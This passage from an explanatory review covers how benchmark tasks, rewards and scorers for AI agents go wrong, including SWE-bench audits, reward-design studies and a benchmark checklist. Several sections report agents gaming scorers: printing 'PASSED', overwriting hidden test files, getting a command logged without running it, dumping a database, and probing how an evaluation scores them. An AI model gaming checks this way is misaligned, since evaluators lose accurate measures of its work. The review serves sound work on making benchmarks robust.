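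The two faults can also hide each other. A function name missing from the instruction does little harm while the agent can copy it from the official repair. If the designer closes the leak without fixing the instruction, a capable agent will start to fail that task. Some of the 14.1 points Opus lost may therefore be due to the tests.

Dan and colleagues fixed both problems together. In their version, the agent can connect only to the server that runs its model, and the scorer applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project. The original scorer ran in the environment the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and pass without repairing anything.

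### How far the audits agree

OpenAI has a stake in the results of these audits. It sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and its models look better if their failures are the tests' fault. It also helped build Verified. But it reported that its own GPT-5.2 had probably benefited from memory, and it withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

People outside the company had found similar problems in Pro earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, examined 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. In another, the official code was wrong at the time, and the tests reject a correct answer.

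A commenter there who had audited all of Pro estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks were unsolvable, and had heard nothing back from the maintainers. When the benchmark's makers, Dan and colleagues, later repaired it, they found missing or contradictory requirements in 156 tasks, or 21 per cent. OpenAI's two reviews found problems in 23 and 25 per cent of tasks, leaving out lenient tests. The audits used different definitions and all relied partly on language models, but the commenter, the benchmark's makers and OpenAI all arrived at about a fifth or a quarter of the tasks.

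The audits agree much less about lenient tests. OpenAI's reviews found them in 4.1 and 9.4 per cent of tasks, and Dan and colleagues in 4.7 per cent, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found them in 23 per cent of the sample from Pro's repaired version. The methods explain much of the difference. An auditor who studies failed attempts mostly finds tests that are too strict. To find lenient ones, an auditor has to write wrong solutions on purpose and see whether they pass.

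Claude Opus 5 passes 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired version, which closes the leaks. This confirms that nearly all the tasks are now passable, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out memorization, because the official repairs were public before the models were trained. Running the same models on disguised copies of these tasks, as Chen and colleagues did with Verified, would give some idea of how much of the score depends on memorization.

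## Studies of designers at work and procedures for setting up tasks

The audits of SWE-bench and its successors found faults in finished tasks, but the auditors mostly had to guess how the faults got there. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people make such mistakes. They asked 30 people from four US research universities to write a reward for a learning agent and think aloud as they worked. More than half of the participants were doctoral students, and all had either used or studied reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth.

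### Writing a reward in an hour

The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty. For 200 steps, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

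The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so participants chose four numbers. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise represents the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added their own guidance.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. The food and water moved to new corners for each new agent, and the reward had to work wherever they were. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the exact reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent passed when the corners were opposite.

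One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. As a ranking of single moments, this looks sensible. But the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used:

1. The agent walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty, and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
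2. It eats until it gets thirsty. On average this takes ten steps, nine at 1 and one at −0.35, and earns 8.65.
3. It walks back hungry and thirsty and earns 9 × −1 = −9.

The round trip earns about 2.4 in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The agent reaches the food before it becomes thirsty only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹), so the average trip earns even less.

Most participants (83 per cent) ranked single states like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The participants knew the goal and could see the whole grid, but they misjudged how the agent would use their rewards, like the teacher who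 picks the wrong example because they are wrong about the learner's λ.

Trial and error can hide such a mistake, because a reward may look good with one learner and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. The rankings with discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward led to about 94,000 such steps during training with the lower discount and about 13,000 with the higher one.

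The participants also tended to discard good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was low, at 20,000 more steps without hunger in a million steps of training, but some differences were far larger. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

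The study covers only one small game, and the participants had an hour. Experienced designers with more time might do better, but they also seem to work by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had used it to design their latest reward.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs and studied ten of them in detail. They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward.

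| Question | Findings or examples |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 clearly did, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a trip that ends in a crash a higher total than staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers have |
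| Can the agent earn more by behaving badly? | Nothing catastrophic, but one program kept to the centre of a race track when another line was faster |
| Does it leave out a result that matters? | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Does it count a result twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by watching the agent learn? | All 8 whose authors described their process |
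| Does the paper describe the task fully? | 1 of 10 did |

A reward can favour crashing over staying parked. Suppose it gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 7 for a collision. A car that crashes after 10 km earns 10 − 7 = 3 points, while a parked car earns 0. Raising the penalty to 15 points lowers the crashed car's score to −5, so the parked car correctly scores higher.

That reward still accepts far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure this by finding the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

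G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward. Here 0 = 20p − 5(1 − p), so p = 0.2, and driving pays if the car arrives on more than one trip in five. This works out at one crash every 15 km, since a crash cancels the reward for 15 km of driving. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can manage 100,000 km per crash would have to deduct 100,000 points.

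Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards in the review, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers are estimated to. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.

If the penalty is huge, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. Either way, the true reward stays fixed, because it represents what the designer wants, which doesn't depend on how well the current agent drives.

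Comparing trips only works if the designer thinks of the right trips. The designers in the review could easily have calculated the total for a parked car, but apparently few of them did. Choosing difficult situations is not enough either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes driving scenes in which to test a reward, and some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. These tests used simulated designers, so it is still unclear how much the method helps real ones.

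*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a score that measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs. The paper warns that the score can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Known but unstated, or not foreseen

People who write instructions for language-model agents also leave things out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined a sample of user sessions from the SWE-chat data set. In 56 per cent of those sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary.

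This figure mixes two kinds of omission. A user may have known that file names in the project are always lower-case and not thought to mention it, or may have realised only after seeing the first result that the program has to handle empty files. The follow-up message can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one could ask the user about the detail before the agent starts and see whether they answer at once, which shows they already knew it, or have to think about it first.

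Knox and colleagues' review contains a rough version of this test. Nine of the ten papers left out part of the reward, the discount, the conditions for ending a run or the length of a time step, and the researchers supplied the missing details when asked. Familiarity with the task may explain some of these omissions, but so may lack of space.

| Fault | Probable origin | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
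| A driving paper doesn't say when a run ends | The authors knew and didn't write it down | Have an outsider rebuild the task from the text |
| A hidden test requires an unstated function name | The test's author had seen the official repair | Have a programmer who hasn't seen the repair attempt the task |
| A reward works only when food and water are close | The designer didn't work through the distant layout | Compute the best policy for every layout |
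| A crash earns more than staying parked | The designer didn't consider a parked car | Compare totals for very different trips, including doing nothing |
| The agent drinks forever | The designer misjudged how rewards add up | Calculate the total for a whole run |

More careful proofreading is unlikely to help with the first two faults, because designers tend to fill the gaps from memory as they read. For the other three, an outsider reading the instructions may be no more likely than the designer to think of the missing situation, so running the task in many settings is a better way to find these faults. For the same reason, *Inverse Reward Design* has the agent treat a written reward as evidence of the designer's wishes, and Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for that approach.

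Huang and colleagues draw practical advice from their experiments with incomplete instructions, though they haven't tested it. They recommend that users first state constraints, including which data the agent may use and which changes need approval. They suggest users then say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a change already made and, if cost matters, when the agent should stop searching.

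*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives a reason to also name the exact target. It varied the wording of instructions for maintaining software systems while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and hints about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

Users may not notice from the result that they left something out of their request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* warns that a research agent may give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended.

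### Task validity and outcome validity

For benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned experience with such faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They developed it from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own work on benchmarks. It rests on two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the designer wants to measure.
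- *Outcome validity*: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

A third part of the checklist covers how designers report results and known weaknesses.

Of ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some faults had large effects on scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
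|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are meant to be impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them | 38% success without any work |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
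| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, so the scorer looks for parts of pages that no longer exist | 28 points too low for one agent |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which solves 35 per cent of them. An agent that never read an impossible request would leave the booking unchanged, just as an agent that recognised the request was impossible would. A designer who knows the request is impossible may therefore mistake an unchanged booking for proof that the agent recognised this.

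CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, had a similar problem. In one kind of attack, the agent sends the database a question with a command to pause if the answer is yes, then measures the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command. A real attack would leave the command there, but agents could also get it logged by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this one shortcut raised scores by 32.5 per cent.

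Outcome validity and task validity can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug but is marked as failing because it didn't use a function name that the task never stated. If success means fixing the bug, the scorer is wrong and the fault concerns outcome validity. If success includes using the name, the agent failed for lack of information rather than ability, and the fault concerns task validity. The designer has to find and repair the fault in either case. Zhu and colleagues give the agent that does nothing as an example of poor task validity, but later list it under the checks for outcome validity.

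A benchmark's total checklist score is also a poor measure of how far to trust the benchmark. Each satisfied item earns one point, so a benchmark could get a nearly perfect score and still have a fault like SWE-Lancer's.

### When observations are sufficient

The checklist is for finished benchmarks, but Afshar and Li (2024), in *DeLF*, start earlier, when the designer is deciding what the agent will observe. They call an observation space (the set of things the agent can observe) *sufficient* for a task if the agent successfully learns the task "given all other components designed properly", and *necessary* if it is sufficient but would stop being so if the designer removed any one part.

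One example is a program that recommends products one at a time and learns what a customer likes. If the program acts only on its current observation, the customer's purchase history is sufficient, but the latest decision alone is not. If the program remembers earlier observations, the latest decision is enough, because the program can build up the history itself. Likewise, the wall sensors in the seven-square maze are sufficient only for an agent with memory.

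The available actions and the reward matter too. At the two doors, a sensor that detects the prize is useless if the designer removes the action of looking. If the agent can earn reward forever by drinking, it won't learn to eat, however much it observes. So "sufficient" describes an observation space together with a choice of memory, actions and reward that would make it work.

This makes sufficiency hard to test by training. If the agent learns the task, the observations are sufficient, but if it fails, the cause may be the reward or the algorithm rather than the observations. Afshar and Li know of no systematic way to check sufficiency before training, but a designer can sometimes rule it out by finding two situations that need different actions but would give the agent the same history whatever it did.

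The definition also needs a standard of success. Afshar and Li ask for an optimal or near-optimal policy but don't say whose information the optimum assumes. An agent at the two doors always falls short of someone who knows where the prize is, even with perfect looks. If it is instead compared with the best policy for its own observations, it can succeed by guessing, even with no useful sensors. A designer can avoid both problems by setting a required score in advance, such as 0.9 at the two doors.

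A task can have more than one necessary observation space. For example, if the agent observes both the number of its square and its coordinates, the designer can remove either one but not both.

*DeLF* has GPT-4 propose the observations and actions from a short description and write the environment's code. In four test environments, the code ran after between two and just under ten rounds of corrections. Afshar and Li evaluated the method by the length of the description and the number of corrections, so the results show how quickly a designer gets working code but not whether the observations are sufficient. *Task analysis for teaching cumulative learners* proposes a more manual procedure, in which a teacher uses knowledge of the task and the learner to break the task down by its actions, features and functions. The list of features could serve as a first draft of what the agent has to observe.

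### A trial by someone with the agent's information

A designer can check a finished task by having a person attempt it with only the information that the agent will get:

1. Choose someone with the right skills who didn't help design the task and hasn't seen the solution or the scorer.
2. Give them the agent's instruction, files, tools and limits, and answer no questions that the agent couldn't ask.
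3. Have them note every assumption they make.
4. Score their result with the real scorer.
5. If they fail, have someone who knows the whole task judge whether their solution was reasonable. If it was, repair the instruction or the scorer.
6. Repeat the trial with a new person, because the first one now knows too much.

Dan and colleagues similarly had a second engineer solve each repaired task in SWE-Bench Pro from the new instruction alone. One trial may not be enough, because in the redrawn mazes one person in four would meet the four-step pass mark by luck.

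Zhu and colleagues recommend a different test, a program that solves the task automatically. Running it can show that the software works and that the scorer accepts a correct solution. But if the program's author knows requirements that the instruction leaves out, the program will still pass. It is also useful to test an agent that does nothing, since the task is faulty if that agent passes.

A success in the human trial is more informative than a failure. If the person had only the information the agent gets, a success shows that this information was enough for at least one person. A failure may only mean that the person lacked skill or got bored. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports failures of both kinds among skilled contractors paid to attempt tasks for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The pay scheme also encouraged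 some contractors to guess or give up early. Every task was completed from its instructions by at least one person, but many of these successes came from METR's own staff, who may have known more about the tasks than an outsider would.

### Maintainers and contractors

Kwa and colleagues measure a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. They therefore needed people's working times as well as their success rates, and the result depends on which people they time.

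To find out how much knowing the code mattered, the researchers gave five recent issues from one of their own software projects to the project's maintainers, who knew the code, and to outside contractors, who had to learn it as they went. A maintainer then graded the work like any other proposed change, giving a 1 to work that was acceptable as it was. The researchers could compare times for four pieces of work.

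| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and two of them still produced worse work. Three AI models attempted the same issues, and their success rates were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times and much lower than one would expect from the maintainers'. For example, issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts.

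Four comparisons from one project are too few to give a reliable ratio. The direction is plausible, though, since the agents also started without knowing the project. If a designer uses the maintainers' time as the baseline, a model may seem unable to do five-minute jobs when it actually lacks what the maintainers learned over months. Contractors are a fairer baseline for testing the model's ability.

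Maintainers are the right comparison for a company deciding whether to use an agent. They took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempt, so an agent that does a five-minute job for them may save them little time even when it succeeds.

People and agents given the same files still differ in what they already know. The contractors often had to look up tools that the project used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code. A matched baseline removes the gap created by the instructions, but not the differences in prior knowledge.

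Scoring also needed inside knowledge. When several maintainers graded the same work, their scores correlated at 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors. So the best scorer may be someone who knows much more than the person or agent doing the task, as long as the grade doesn't depend on facts that only the scorer could know.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent speed of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, time horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for similar models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified may explain some of this difference. The estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and for the easiest tasks they were shorter than the contractors' times. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so their horizons come out too short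 and later progress looks too fast.

People also spend time on things that have little to do with a task's difficulty. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Reading time may partly explain this, because a model reads the same instructions in seconds.

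### How much of the scorer to disclose

A designer can make the instructions match the scorer by telling the agent exactly how the scorer works. This is fairer, but it makes the scorer easier to game.

Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 12 and the scorer accepts only replies that begin with "Answer:". An agent that writes "The result is 12" fails because it wasn't told the required format, which has nothing to do with maths. The designer loses nothing by stating the format, because it doesn't help anyone find 12. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues therefore ask designers to state such formats.

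Suppose the scorer accepts any reply that contains "12". An agent that knows this can pass by listing every number from 1 to 100. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in τ-bench, where an agent could pass some tasks by printing the whole database. Here the designer should repair the scorer so that it accepts only one answer, after which disclosing the rule does no harm.

Some scorers can't be repaired so completely. A program's tests cover only a limited number of inputs, and an agent that knows them can write a program that works only for those inputs. For example, an agent that can do 70 of 100 tasks will score 50 if unstated requirements make it fail 20 of those 70. If the designer publishes the tests, the agent may pass all 70, fake another 15, and score 85. Stating the requirements and withholding the test inputs would bring the score close to 70.

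For many tasks, the agent should likewise know what counts as success, while the designer can withhold the particular cases used to check it. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception because finding out what counts as winning is part of the test. Some coding tasks are also exceptions because a full statement of the requirements would give away the solution. In such cases, the designer should drop the task or make clear that the score also measures how well the agent infers what it wasn't told.

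Withholding test cases works only if the agent can't reach them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but the agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. A designer who keeps part of a scorer secret should therefore run it on a machine the agent can't access.

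Keeping a scorer secret protects it much less in training, where the agent makes thousands of attempts and receives a reward after each. The agent gradually learns from these rewards which behavior scores well, even if nobody describes the scorer. Knox and colleagues illustrate the usual result with a car that gets a reward for progress and learns to drive in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching its destination.
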